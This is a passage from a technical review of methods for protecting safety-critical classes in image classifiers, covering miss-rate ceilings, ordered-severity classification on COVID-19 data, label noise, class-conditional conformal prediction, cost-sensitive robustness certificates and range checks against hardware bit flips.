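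$$\min_\phi\; P(\text{false alarm}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{miss}) \le \alpha$$

Here $\phi$ is the classifier, and each probability is an error rate within one class, so the ceiling does not depend on how common the classes are. The best classifier compares how likely the image is under each class and uses the threshold at which the miss rate just reaches the ceiling.

Every ceiling on the miss rate also implies a weight for a miss relative to a false alarm. Suppose a detector's raw scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 3 for pedestrians and 0 for everything else, and 2% of the images show pedestrians. The last column gives the weight at which the least-cost rule would choose the same threshold.

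| Ceiling on missed pedestrians | False alarms among other images | Implied price of a miss, in needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.8% | 76 |
| 1% | 25.0% | 585 |
| 0.1% | 53.6% | about 5,800 |

With this detector, a 0.1% ceiling on missed pedestrians would make the car brake for more than half of all images without a pedestrian. Finding a better detector would be preferable to enforcing that ceiling.

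Putting a weight on missed pedestrians and setting a ceiling on the miss rate lead to different results when conditions get worse. Suppose fog lowers the centre of the pedestrian scores from 3 to 2, and the engineers choose a new threshold. If they keep the weight of 76, both kinds of error increase, and the detector misses 11% of pedestrians and raises false alarms on 22% of the other images. If they keep the ceiling of 5%, only false alarms increase, to 36% of the other images.

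A ceiling on the miss rate seems better for a requirement that outsiders have to check, since they can measure the rate without agreeing on how much weight to give an injury. But the engineers should still work out the weight that the ceiling implies. A very high weight suggests that the ceiling is too strict for the detector, and a low one suggests that they could protect pedestrians more.

### Ceilings on several classes

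With more than two classes, the engineers may want a ceiling for pedestrians and another for cyclists. Tian and Feng write $R_k$ for the share of class $k$ that the classifier $\phi$ gets wrong, and look for the solution to

$$\min_\phi \sum_k w_k R_k(\phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad R_k(\phi) \le \alpha_k \text{ for each protected class } k$$

The weights $w_k$ express how much the remaining errors matter. Solving this directly is hard, so they turn the ceilings back into prices. Each protected class gets an extra penalty $\lambda_k \ge 0$ for exceeding its ceiling:

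$$F = \sum_k w_k R_k + \sum_{k\ \text{protected}} \lambda_k (R_k - \alpha_k)$$

For fixed penalties, minimising $F$ is an ordinary cost-sensitive problem. The cost of an error on class $k$ is $(w_k + \lambda_k)/\pi_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the share of all examples that belong to class $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is zero if the class is unprotected. The best classifier multiplies each class's probability by its cost and picks the class with the largest product.

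The algorithm then searches for the penalties that make this minimum as large as possible. If the classifier would meet a ceiling without a penalty, the penalty for that ceiling stays at zero. Otherwise, the penalty rises until the error rate falls to the ceiling.

Sometimes no classifier can meet all the ceilings. A classifier can always meet the ceiling for one class by giving every input that class's label, but it then misses every input from the other classes. Suppose 10% of pedestrian images look exactly like 10% of cyclist images. Whichever label the classifier gives these images, the miss rates for the two classes must add up to at least 10%, so it can't meet a 4% ceiling on both.

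If both penalties are set to 51, they contribute at least 51 × (0.10 − 0.08) = 1.02 to $F$, and higher penalties would contribute more. If the weights add up to 1, the weighted error of any classifier is at most 1, so a minimum of $F$ above 1 proves that no classifier meets the ceilings. In practice the algorithm works with estimates, so it can occasionally reach this conclusion by mistake. If the conclusion is correct, the engineers need a better sensor or looser ceilings, or they could merge the two classes if the car treats both in the same way.

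Tian and Feng tested two versions of the method. One uses the same data to estimate the probabilities and to set the penalties, while the other splits the data between the two tasks. On 13,611 images of seven kinds of dry bean, they set ceilings of 5%, 1% and 3% on how often three of the kinds could be missed. Four ordinary classifiers met only the 1% ceiling. Most of the adapted ones came close to all three, but a random forest that used the same data for both tasks exceeded one of them, probably because it had overfitted.

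Putting ceilings on the error rates of some classes usually increases errors on the unprotected ones. In a simulation with ceilings on two of three classes, errors on the third class rose. But a ceiling can also help the unprotected classes when the ordinary classifier is already below it. On satellite images of soil, the ordinary classifiers made fewer errors on grey soil than its ceiling of 15% allowed. The adapted versions let that error rate rise, which made it easier to limit errors on the other classes, so the average error over all classes increased only slightly.

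The same approach can limit how often one class is mistaken for another specific class, which suits safety-critical classes well. Engineers could limit "pedestrian predicted as background" to 1% and set a looser limit for "pedestrian predicted as cyclist". Tian and Feng give algorithms and proofs for this version, but no experiments.

Their method needs accurate class probabilities, and even with them it only brings the error rate close to the ceiling. The rate may end up slightly above the ceiling as easily as below it, which is an important weakness for safety.

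### Classes in order of severity

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data*, offer a stronger guarantee for classes with a natural order, such as severe, moderate and healthy. They limit the *under-classification error*, which is the share of a class that gets a less severe label. This error includes severe patients labelled moderate, but not moderate patients labelled severe.

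The classifier checks the classes one at a time, starting with the most severe:

1. If the probability of "severe" is at least $t_1$, it answers "severe".
2. Otherwise, it divides the probability of "moderate" by that of "healthy". If the result is at least $t_2$, it answers "moderate".
3. Otherwise, it answers "healthy".

To set $t_1$, the team keeps back $n$ severe patients whose data played no part in training, sorts their scores and uses the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold. Whether this is strict enough depends on chance. Let $q$ be the score below which exactly a share $\alpha$ of all severe patients fall. The threshold is too high only if it lies above $q$, which means that fewer than $k$ of the $n$ patients scored below $q$. Each patient does so with probability $\alpha$, so the chance that exactly $m$ of them do is

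$$b_m = \frac{n!}{m!\,(n-m)!}\,\alpha^m(1-\alpha)^{n-m}$$

The chance of breaking the ceiling is therefore at most $b_0 + b_1 + \dots + b_{k-1}$.

The *order-statistic rule* uses the largest $k$ for which this chance is at most a chosen tolerance $\delta$. The guarantee holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or poor, though poor scores make the classifier less useful.

The strictest possible choice is $k = 1$, where the threshold is the lowest score of all. The chance of breaking the ceiling is then $(1-\alpha)^n$. For a ceiling of 5% at 95% confidence, this has to be no more than 0.05:

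$$0.95^{58} \approx 0.051, \qquad 0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

The engineers therefore need at least 59 held-out examples of the class. For a ceiling of 1%, they would need 299.

Examples beyond the minimum allow a higher threshold, so the other classes produce fewer false alarms. With only 59 examples, the classifier must flag anything that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring one, and on average it will miss 1.7% of the class, far less than the limit allows. With the 200 pedestrians in the camera test, the rule would use the fifth-lowest score as the threshold and miss 2.5% on average. With 1,000, it would use the 39th-lowest and miss 3.9%.

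The guarantee assumes that the held-out examples are independent and resemble future ones. Video frames of the same pedestrian aren't independent, so 59 of them don't count as 59 examples.

Setting $t_2$ takes more care, because the first step has already labeled some moderate patients "severe", and they can no longer be under-classified. If only half of the moderate patients reach the second step, that step can under-classify about 10% of them and still meet an overall ceiling of 5%. Wang and colleagues add a margin because they have to estimate the fraction who reach the second step from data.

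In a simulation with logistic regression, this refinement cut the share of the least severe class mislabelled as the middle class from 8.2% to 4.6%. Under-classification of the middle class rose from 0.6% to 2.0%, still well below the ceiling.

The team also tried the shortcut of placing $t_1$ where 5% of the held-out severe examples fall below it. In the worst 5% of 1,000 simulated runs, the true error was at least 7.4%, compared with 4.5% under the order-statistic rule. The shortcut meets the ceiling on average, but any single system has close to a 50% chance of exceeding it.

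Each ceiling also has its own allowed chance of failing, and these chances add up. If two ceilings are each set at 95% confidence, the probability that both hold is only guaranteed to be at least 90%, and this guarantee weakens with each additional class that has a ceiling.

### Results on COVID-19 severity

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 864 people: 318 with severe COVID-19, 353 with mild or moderate disease and 193 who were healthy. The classifiers predicted these categories from gene activity in blood cells. They combined four ways of summarising the gene data with three kinds of classifier and ran each combination on 50 random splits of the data.

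In all twelve combinations, ordinary training under-classified on average more than 20% of severe patients, the class that mattered most, and in many combinations more than 40%. It under-classified only about 10% of moderate patients. The team then set both ceilings at 20%, with a tolerance of 20%. The adapted classifiers met both ceilings in every combination, and the overall error rose only slightly.

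Most of the extra errors gave people a label that was too severe. In many combinations, however, the ordinary classifier missed moderate patients at a rate well below the limit. The algorithm let that rate rise, within the limit, so that it could label fewer healthy people as moderate.

These ceilings are loose for a medical decision. A classifier that meets them could still give one in five severe patients a milder label, and there is up to a one in five chance that it mislabels more. The team held out about 111 severe patients for setting the threshold, enough for a ceiling of 5% at 95% confidence. A ceiling that strict would probably have caused many more false alarms, so the small rise in overall error under the looser ceilings is weak evidence of how much a strict one would add.

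*HNPclassifier* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) implements the method as an R package. Users enter the order of the classes, the ceilings and the tolerances, and can supply scores from their own classifier. The package handles any number of classes, but it searches through combinations of thresholds, and five classes with 100 candidates for each threshold it has to search give a million combinations. Users can skip the search and set each threshold to its highest permitted value, which keeps the ceilings but may cause more errors elsewhere.

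The method suits road traffic less well than disease. If the classes were ranked in an order such as pedestrian, cyclist, car and background, predicting "cyclist" for a pedestrian would count as just as bad as predicting "background". The method also sets no limit on errors in the other direction, which can cause needless braking.

### When the labels are wrong

All these ceilings apply to the labels in the data, which may be wrong. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) cites an estimate that about 5% of labels in real datasets are incorrect.

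Wrong labels can make a classifier too cautious. Suppose 5% of the images labelled "pedestrian" really show background. A classifier that misses 2% of real pedestrians and correctly recognises 95% of background images would seem to miss 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 95% = 6.65% of pedestrians. To get below a ceiling of 5%, the engineers would lower the threshold and cause false alarms for no benefit. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier work on two-class problems found this pattern.

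Labelling errors are more dangerous when annotators overlook members of the safety-critical class, because the measured miss rate can then be too low. Suppose there are 1,000 pedestrians and the annotators overlook the 50 who are hardest to see. If the classifier misses those 50 and 19 of the others, its measured miss rate is 2% (19 of 950), but its true miss rate is 6.9% (69 of 1,000).

Zhang and colleagues jointly estimate the true class probabilities and how often annotators confuse the classes. The labelled data alone can't determine both, because different combinations of true classes and labelling errors can produce the same data. They therefore assume a particular mathematical form for how the classes differ. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the true label of each example and refitting the model, then passes the corrected probabilities to Tian and Feng's method. They report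 results close to those obtained when the labelling errors are known perfectly, on both simulated and real data.

But the method also assumes that labelling errors depend only on the true class and not on the image. That assumption fails for the 50 overlooked pedestrians, whom annotators missed because they were hard to see. For a safety-critical class, it seems wiser to have several people check the labels of the held-out examples. This is affordable because a few hundred images are enough to set a threshold for a ceiling of 5%.

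### Answering with a set of labels

*Conformal prediction* lets a classifier output a set of labels instead of just one, and the set contains the true label at a chosen rate, such as 95%. In its basic form, the rate is an average over all inputs, so it does little to protect a rare class. In the camera test, sets that never included "pedestrian" could still contain the true label for 98% of the images.

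*Class-conditional* conformal prediction sets a separate limit $\alpha_k$ on how often the true label is left out for each class $k$. The engineers sort the class-$k$ scores of $n_k$ held-out examples of that class from lowest to highest and use the score at position $\lfloor \alpha_k(n_k+1) \rfloor$ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding down. A new image gets label $k$ in its set if its score for $k$ is at least that threshold. If the image belongs to class $k$, its score is equally likely to fall at any position among the held-out scores, so the chance of leaving out the true label is at most $\alpha_k$.

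Suppose the thresholds are 0.04 for pedestrian, 0.06 for cyclist, 0.10 for car and 0.20 for background. The person in the dark coat then gets the set "pedestrian, cyclist, background", which doesn't rule out a person.

This method limits the miss rate only on average, over all the held-out samples that the engineers might have drawn. With 200 held-out pedestrians and a miss-rate limit of 5%, it uses the tenth-lowest score, while the order-statistic rule uses the fifth-lowest. With the tenth-lowest score from the sample they drew, there is about a 45% chance that the true miss rate is above 5%. But the method needs only 19 examples of a class, compared with 59 for the order-statistic rule.

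Class-conditional conformal prediction lets engineers set a different maximum miss rate for each class, such as 1% for pedestrians and 10% for cars. Wang and colleagues distinguish their approach from conformal prediction, which they describe as treating all classes equally, but that description need not apply to the class-conditional form.

A low pedestrian threshold makes the sets for other classes larger, because it adds "pedestrian" to the sets of many hedges and parked cars. A set with all four labels gives the car no information about which class is correct. If the car brakes whenever the set contains "pedestrian", it behaves as it would with an ordinary threshold on the pedestrian score, with the same false alarms. The sets are more useful if the system has a milder response to doubt, such as slowing down until the next images make the class clear, or asking a person to decide.

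## Robustness certificates for critical confusions

A ceiling on the miss rate holds only for images that resemble the held-out ones, and an attacker can make images that don't. The altered images in the traffic sign attacks were *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier give a wrong label. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers usually limit the size of the change with a number $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed $\epsilon$, so the attacker can change many pixels a little or a few pixels a lot.

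A *certificate* is a proof that no change up to a given size can alter the classifier's output for one particular input in a stated way. The largest size for which the proof holds is the *certified radius*. Testing a classifier against known attacks can't provide this proof, because a stronger attack may exist. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, point out that new attacks have repeatedly broken defences that worked against older ones. However, a certificate doesn't prove that the output is correct. If the classifier already labels a pedestrian as background, a certificate can only prove that the label stays wrong under changes within the certified radius.

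### How unevenly attacks hit the classes

The most common defence is *adversarial training*. For each training image, an algorithm searches for the small change that increases the network's error the most, then adjusts the network to label the changed image correctly. Adversarial training minimises the average error over all images, and some classes end up far better protected than others.

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an adversarially trained network under attack still recognised 71.9% of ships but only 21.2% of cats in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Every class has the same number of images, so rarity can't explain the gap. Zhi and colleagues suggest that cats are closer to dogs, birds and deer than ships are to any other class, and an attacker who will accept any wrong label takes the nearest one.

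The pattern has been known since 2021, and Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, credit three papers from that year. Benz and colleagues measured gaps of more than 30 percentage points between classes. Xu and colleagues named the problem "robust fairness" and tried to fix it with class weights. Tian and colleagues found that the same kinds of class are repeatedly weak.

Later methods give the weak classes more weight during training. The table shows some of Zhi and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a strong combination of four attacks.

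| Training method | Average accuracy under attack | Worst class under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 47.0% | 18.8% |
| TRADES (balances errors on clean and attacked images) | 49.5% | 24.5% |
| WAT (concentrates on the worst class) | 46.8% | 30.9% |
| CODAT (Zhi and colleagues' method) | 46.6% | 32.3% |

CODAT chooses the class weights under which the current network performs worst, but limits how far they can move from equal weights. Without that limit, all the weight would go to a single class, which can make training unstable. Compared with TRADES, CODAT's average accuracy is 3 points lower and its worst-class accuracy is 8 points higher. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, none of the seven methods tested exceeded 2% accuracy on the worst class.

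*Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) instead uses the confusion matrix under attack to bound the error on the worst class. It proves that this error is at most a constant times the matrix's spectral norm (the most the matrix can stretch any vector), plus a term that shrinks as the smallest class gets more training images. The method therefore adds a penalty to training that pushes this norm down. On CIFAR-10 under attack, a large network averaged 63.3% accuracy but reached only 35.1% on its worst class. Two more rounds of training with the penalty raised worst-class accuracy to 39.3% and lowered the average to 62.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, another network averaged 31.3% and scored 0% on its worst class. The penalty raised worst-class accuracy to 4%, which is two images out of 50.

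Shah and colleagues scored 22 public networks class by class. Their score for an image is zero if the network mislabels it, and otherwise grows with the gap between the network's output for the true class and its next highest output. Cats were the lowest-scoring class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and dogs were in the other four. Two of the five ImageNet networks had a class with a score of zero.

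The score is described as a certified distance, but it depends on a temperature setting that sharpens or flattens the network's outputs without changing any predicted label. Adjusting this setting raised one ImageNet network's score from 0.55 to 0.80, although the network made the same mistakes. It seems safer to use the scores to compare classes than to treat them as proven distances.

Shah and colleagues also conclude that more robust networks treat classes less equally, because these networks have a larger gap between their best and worst classes. But the network with the smallest gap (0.11) had a score of only 0.05 for its weakest class, while the one with the largest gap (0.43) had 0.22. The second network is better for the weakest class, so equality between classes is a poor goal for safety.

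The worst class is also a poor guide to which classes need protection. These training methods help whichever class is most vulnerable to the attacks, even if its errors harm nobody.

### Counting only the harmful changes

*Cost-sensitive robustness* counts only changes that cause a safety-critical confusion. Let $\Omega_j$ be the set of labels $k$ that are harmful for class $j$, meaning $C_{jk} > 0$ in the cost matrix. An image of class $j$ is robust in this sense if no permitted change gives it a label in $\Omega_j$. For the braking car, $\Omega_{\text{pedestrian}}$ might contain "car" and "background", in which case a change that gets a pedestrian labelled "cyclist" wouldn't count.

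Zhang and Evans published the first method that certifies this property and trains for it. They built on a certificate that Wong and Kolter had developed for networks whose units output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. The set of outputs that permitted changes can produce is too complicated to search, so the method encloses it in a larger, simpler shape. It then calculates $J_k$, a lower bound on the true class's score minus class $k$'s score within that shape. If $J_k$ is positive for every harmful label $k$, the image is certified. If $J_k$ is negative for any of them, the image may still be safe, because the simpler shape also contains outputs that no permitted change can produce.

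The cost matrix enters through a second term in the training loss. Each image of a sensitive class $j$ contributes

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{k\in\Omega_j} C_{jk}\,e^{-J_k}\Big)$$

Zhang and Evans average this term within each sensitive class, multiply it by a constant $\alpha$ and add it to the ordinary loss on unchanged images. Confusions with a cost of zero add nothing. With a proven lead of 3, a single harmful label adds 0.05 if its cost is 1 and 0.40 if its cost is 10, so training puts more weight on preventing the second confusion.

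They compared this with training that protects every class against every confusion. The table gives the share of sensitive test images without a certificate. The digits are from MNIST, where each pixel can change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The photographs are from CIFAR-10, where the limit is 2/255 on the same scale.

| Harmful confusions | General training | Cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|
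| Digit 4 as 9 | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| Any other digit as 1 | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Any odd digit as any other digit | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| Frog as bird | 19.9% | 1.2% |
| Dog as anything else | 57.2% | 28.9% |

The gains are largest when few confusions count, because the network doesn't have to use capacity on the rest. Errors on unchanged images stayed about the same for the digits and fell for the photographs. Part of that fall may not come from the cost matrix, because the general training had no constant like $\alpha$ to balance robustness against ordinary accuracy.

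Zhang and Evans also found that cost-sensitive training without the certificate doesn't protect against attacks, so class weights and thresholds like those in the previous section can't replace training with the certificate.

The method's main weakness is that it can handle only small networks, and Zhang and Evans call their own models toys. In the worst case, the computation grows with the square of the network's size. An approximation made it possible to use a network with four convolutional layers on the photographs, but that network mislabelled more than a quarter of them even without an attack.

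### Certificates from noise

*Randomized smoothing*, which Cohen and colleagues introduced as a certification method in 2019, works with networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of each copy, and has the network label each one. The *smoothed classifier* returns the most frequent label.

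Let $p_k$ be the share of noisy copies with label $k$, and $y$ the true class. If $y$ is the most frequent label, no change with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_y) - \Phi^{-1}\big(\max_{k\neq y} p_k\big)\Big]$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. The formula has a simple explanation. Changing the image by a length $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r/\sigma$ standard deviations. At worst, this lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p_y)$ by $r/\sigma$ and raises the runner-up's value by the same amount, so the runner-up can't catch up until $2r/\sigma$ equals the gap between them.

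Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, adapted this certificate to a cost matrix by changing which rival it considers. The *groupwise radius* uses the most frequent harmful label, and the *pairwise radius* uses one particular harmful label $j$:

$$r_{group} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_y) - \Phi^{-1}\big(\max_{k\in\Omega_y} p_k\big)\Big], \qquad r_{pair} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_y) - \Phi^{-1}(p_j)\Big]$$

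Suppose the noise is 0.5 and the network labels 80% of the noisy copies of a pedestrian as pedestrian, 15% as cyclist, 3% as car and 2% as background.

| What the certificate rules out | Strongest rival | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Any label except "pedestrian" | Cyclist, 0.15 | 0.47 |
| "Car" and "background" | Car, 0.03 | 0.68 |
| "Background" | Background, 0.02 | 0.72 |

The radius in the last row is 0.25 × (0.842 + 2.054) = 0.72. An attacker who changes the image by a length of 0.6 might get the smoothed classifier to output "cyclist", but can't get it to output "car" or "background". The network is the same in every row. The standard certificate understates how safe this pedestrian is, because its radius depends on a confusion that may be harmless.

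Xin and colleagues prove that $r_{pair} \ge r_{group} \ge r$ as long as the most frequent label isn't a harmful one. The first term is the same in all three formulas. The second depends on the largest share among all wrong labels in $r$, among only the harmful labels in $r_{group}$, and on the share of a single label in $r_{pair}$, and a maximum over fewer labels can't be larger. If every wrong label is harmful, the groupwise and standard radii are equal and the cost matrix brings no benefit.

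The formulas would also work for an image of a pedestrian whose most frequent label is "cyclist", since they could still rule out the label "background". But Xin and colleagues set the radius of every mislabelled image to zero, which is stricter than the cost matrix requires.

### Estimating the radius

Nobody can calculate the shares exactly, so the algorithm estimates them from a limited number of noisy copies. It uses a small first batch to guess the most frequent label and a larger second batch to count labels. It then estimates each share cautiously, with only a small probability of being wrong.

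The standard procedure estimates only a lower limit for the top share and assumes that a single rival label gets all the rest. With 10,000 copies, 8,000 of them labelled "pedestrian", and a permitted failure probability of 0.1%, this gives a radius of about 0.40. Xin and colleagues also count the copies given each harmful label and calculate an upper limit for that label's share. They assign half the permitted failure probability to the top share and divide the other half equally among the harmful labels. If 200 copies are labelled "background" and only that label is harmful, the radius rises to about 0.69.

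Splitting the failure probability makes each estimate slightly more cautious, so the standard procedure sometimes gives the larger radius. In a test on images of cats, this happened for 1% to 2% of images with one harmful label and about 20% with nine. The algorithm returns whichever radius is larger. The proof covers each estimate separately, and the failure probability for the larger radius could be up to 1.5 times the stated value. Engineers can correct this by choosing a smaller failure probability at the start.

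### Training for a larger radius

The new radii apply to any existing network, but training can also enlarge them. The radius can't serve as a training target because it is computed from label counts, which a tiny adjustment to the network usually leaves unchanged. Xin and colleagues replace the counts with the network's average scores over noisy copies, which change smoothly. Their method, Margin-CS, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for each image whose approximate radius lies between zero and a target value. The penalty equals the difference between the radius and the target. Sensitive images get one penalty for each harmful label, multiplied by that label's cost. The target is 16 for sensitive images and 4 for ordinary ones, so training continues to enlarge the radii of sensitive images for longer.

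The team tested four cost matrices on CIFAR-10, with noise of 0.5. The table gives the share of sensitive test images with a groupwise radius above 0.5, with overall accuracy in brackets. MACER enlarges the radius for all classes alike. Reweighted SmoothAdv trains on attacked images and gives the sensitive classes extra weight.

| Harmful confusions | MACER | Reweighted SmoothAdv | Margin-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
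| Cat as anything else | 27.3% (65.9%) | 53.5% (66.1%) | 54.8% (67.5%) |
| Bird or deer as anything else | 29.1% (65.9%) | 43.3% (67.2%) | 46.8% (67.3%) |
| Cat as dog | 54.3% (65.8%) | 80.4% (66.1%) | 92.4% (67.3%) |
| Cat as bird, deer or dog | 38.5% (65.8%) | 75.3% (66.1%) | 80.4% (67.5%) |

When every error on cats counts, simple reweighting works almost as well as Margin-CS. Margin-CS is clearly better when the only error that counts is confusing cats with dogs, probably because a class weight is the same whichever wrong label the model predicts.

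The team also compared Margin-CS with Zhang and Evans's method on a single harmful confusion, using noise of 0.25. Both methods certified about 93% of the sensitive images at a radius of 0.25, but overall accuracy was 80.9% for Margin-CS and 61.2% for the older method.

More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy, because it hides details that the network needs. With the simplest training method, overall accuracy was 79.3% at a noise level of 0.25 and 65.4% at 0.5.

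Although accuracy in the table is stable, errors also shift between classes. When every error on cats counted, Margin-CS mislabelled 11.1% of unaltered cat images, compared with 40.1% for MACER. But it labelled 44.3% of dogs as cats, compared with 13.6% for MACER. In total, it mislabelled 53.5% of dogs, compared with MACER's 31%. Xin and colleagues consider this acceptable because errors on dogs have no cost in that matrix. A similar shift could be dangerous if the two classes were pedestrians and cyclists and a car predicted different paths for them.

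The loss of accuracy also depends on the method's settings. In one series of tests, increasing the weight of the penalties raised the certified share of cats from 22% to 81% and lowered overall accuracy from 69% to 58%. As with a ceiling on misses, an engineer has to decide how much overall accuracy to give up to protect the critical class.

### Street signs and skin lesions

Randomized smoothing also works on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and larger photographs. With "street sign" as the sensitive class, Margin-CS certified 84% of the signs, compared with 58% for the simplest smoothing method. Overall accuracy fell from 58.4% to 53.4%. For traffic lights, Margin-CS raised the certified share from 52% to 76%, and reweighted SmoothAdv reached 78%. These percentages are rough because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class.

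The medical test used HAM10k, a collection of 10,015 photographs of skin lesions. It gave ten times as much weight to labelling a malignant lesion benign as to the opposite error.

| Method | Accuracy | Recall for malignant lesions | Precision for malignant lesions | Certified at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest smoothing | 82.9% | 15.0% | 51.0% | 11.8% |
| MACER | 82.7% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 21.1% |
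| Reweighted SmoothAdv | 81.8% | 23.5% | 39.6% | 21.7% |
| Margin-CS | 83.2% | 41.3% | 52.0% | 34.4% |

Margin-CS is by far the best of these methods, but it still misses almost 59% of the malignant lesions even without an attack. By the paper's counts, about 83% of the lesions are benign, so a program that always answered "benign" would be about as accurate as any of the four. The paper's list of lesion types names one type twice, which leaves some doubt about which lesions are in the malignant class. The test shows that the method can handle medical images, but the resulting classifier is unfit for clinical use.

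### Certificates for one side only

Another approach gives up guarantees for the ordinary class altogether. Suppose a classifier with two classes calculates a single score $g(x)$ and answers "pedestrian" when it is positive. If $g$ is a *convex* function, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl, it never falls below its tangent at any point. For a change $\delta$, this gives

$$g(x+\delta) \ge g(x) + \nabla g(x)\cdot\delta \ge g(x) - \lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

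where $\nabla g(x)$ is the slope at $x$. The score therefore stays positive, and the answer stays "pedestrian", for every change shorter than $g(x)/\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert$. With a score of 3 and a slope of length 4, the certified radius is 0.75. The calculation needs no noisy copies and no allowance for chance.

The tangent gives no such guarantee for an image labelled "background", since a convex score can rise much faster than its tangent. This one-sided guarantee suits a task in which only misses are dangerous. Pfrommer and colleagues proposed such networks in 2023, calling them feature-convex networks. They convert the image into features and then apply a convex score to them. If the features can change by up to $L$ times as much as the image, the radius is divided by $L$.

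Convexity also restricts what the classifier can learn. If it labels two sets of features "background", it must give the same label to everything on the straight line between them. It would therefore always miss a person whose features lie halfway between those of a hedge and a lamp post. In the braking car, engineers would also need a separate safeguard against false alarms, because needless braking can injure someone.

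### What the radius leaves out

The certified changes are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A change with an $\ell_2$ length of 0.5, spread evenly, alters each value by 0.009, or about two of the 255 steps in a normal image file. Darkening the whole image by 0.1 has a length of 5.5, eleven times the certified radius, and so does a sticker that changes 1% of the values from one end of the scale to the other. Fog, dirt on the lens or a branch in front of a pedestrian can easily change an image more than that. Zhang and Evans acknowledge that these norms are an inadequate measure of what people see as similar, and that slightly rotating or shifting an image can also fool a network. A certificate also doesn't cover faults in the computer that runs the network.

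Engineers could use larger radii, but the method soon stops working as the radius grows. In Xin and colleagues' tests with noise of 0.5, cost-sensitive training kept its advantage up to a radius of about 1.5, and beyond that hardly any method could certify anything.

Certificates also don't help with images that the classifier already gets wrong. Even if camera A had a large certified radius for every pedestrian it recognised, the car would still fail to react to the 55 pedestrians the camera labelled as background. It makes sense to reduce such misses first, and to report the certified share of all pedestrians, not just the recognised ones, as Xin and colleagues do for their sensitive classes.

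Training does not guard against a confusion whose entry in the cost matrix is zero, and can make it much more common, as happened with the dogs in the CIFAR-10 test. The hazard analysis therefore has to be complete before training starts. If engineers aren't sure that a confusion is harmless, a small cost is safer than a zero. They should also compare the whole confusion matrix before and after training, including the confusions they consider harmless.

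$\Omega_y$ depends on the true class, which is unknown on the road, so a certificate used there has to start from the predicted label. Suppose the classifier labels an image "background", and a certificate shows that it wouldn't label any image within 0.5 of this one "pedestrian". If an attacker produced this image by altering an original by less than 0.5, the classifier wouldn't have labeled the original "pedestrian" either. The original therefore either showed no pedestrian or showed one that the classifier would have missed without the attack.

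At 12.5 milliseconds per image, the speed of one of the small obstacle detectors, such a check takes about two minutes if it labels 10,000 noisy copies one after another. A clear image needs fewer copies. If 100 copies all get the same label, that proves a radius of about 0.75 with the same noise and failure probability. But without parallel hardware, labelling 100 copies still takes 1.25 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 17 metres in that time.

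## Safeguards around the classifier at run time

Training a network for larger certified radii can move errors from one class to another, so engineers have to retest every critical confusion afterwards. They can also leave the trained network unchanged and add parts around it that catch errors while the system runs. Which part helps depends on whether the computer corrupts a calculation, or the network can't reliably separate certain classes, gives a label that breaks a known rule, or misses an object entirely.

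### How a flipped bit changes a label

A *soft error* is a temporary fault in a chip, for example when a particle of cosmic radiation flips a stored bit. The chip is undamaged, but the network calculates with a wrong number until something overwrites it.

Networks often store each number in 32 bits. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent $e$, and the other 23 hold a fraction $m$ between 0 and 1:

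$$\text{value} = \pm(1+m)\times 2^{\,e-127}$$

A weight of 0.05 equals 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, so its stored exponent is 122, or 01111010 in binary. If the first of those eight bits flips, the stored exponent becomes 250 and the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁷. If the second flips, the weight drops to almost zero. If the last one flips, the weight only doubles. A flip in the fraction changes the weight by at most half.

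A weight of 10³⁷ produces enormous *activations*, the intermediate values that each layer passes to the next. These outweigh everything else the network has calculated, so the network predicts the class whose score they raise most, almost regardless of the image.

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, flipped one random bit per image in three standard networks. When the bit belonged to a weight, the flip changed the label in about 2% of cases. More than 99% of these errors came from flips of the first exponent bit, one of the 32 bits in each weight.

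The harmful flips push activations far outside their usual range, so a simple check can find them. The team ran each network on many training images, recorded the highest activation at chosen points, and added a step at each point that intercepts anything higher. This *range supervision* detected about 99% of the wrong labels caused by flipped weights.

The added step can lower an intercepted value to the recorded maximum or set it to zero. With ten bit flips per image, all in the sign or exponent bits of weights, the unprotected networks mislabeled at least half of the images. Setting intercepted values to zero cut that share to about 1%. Lowering them to the maximum worked less well, perhaps because the corrupted value then stays as high as any genuine one.

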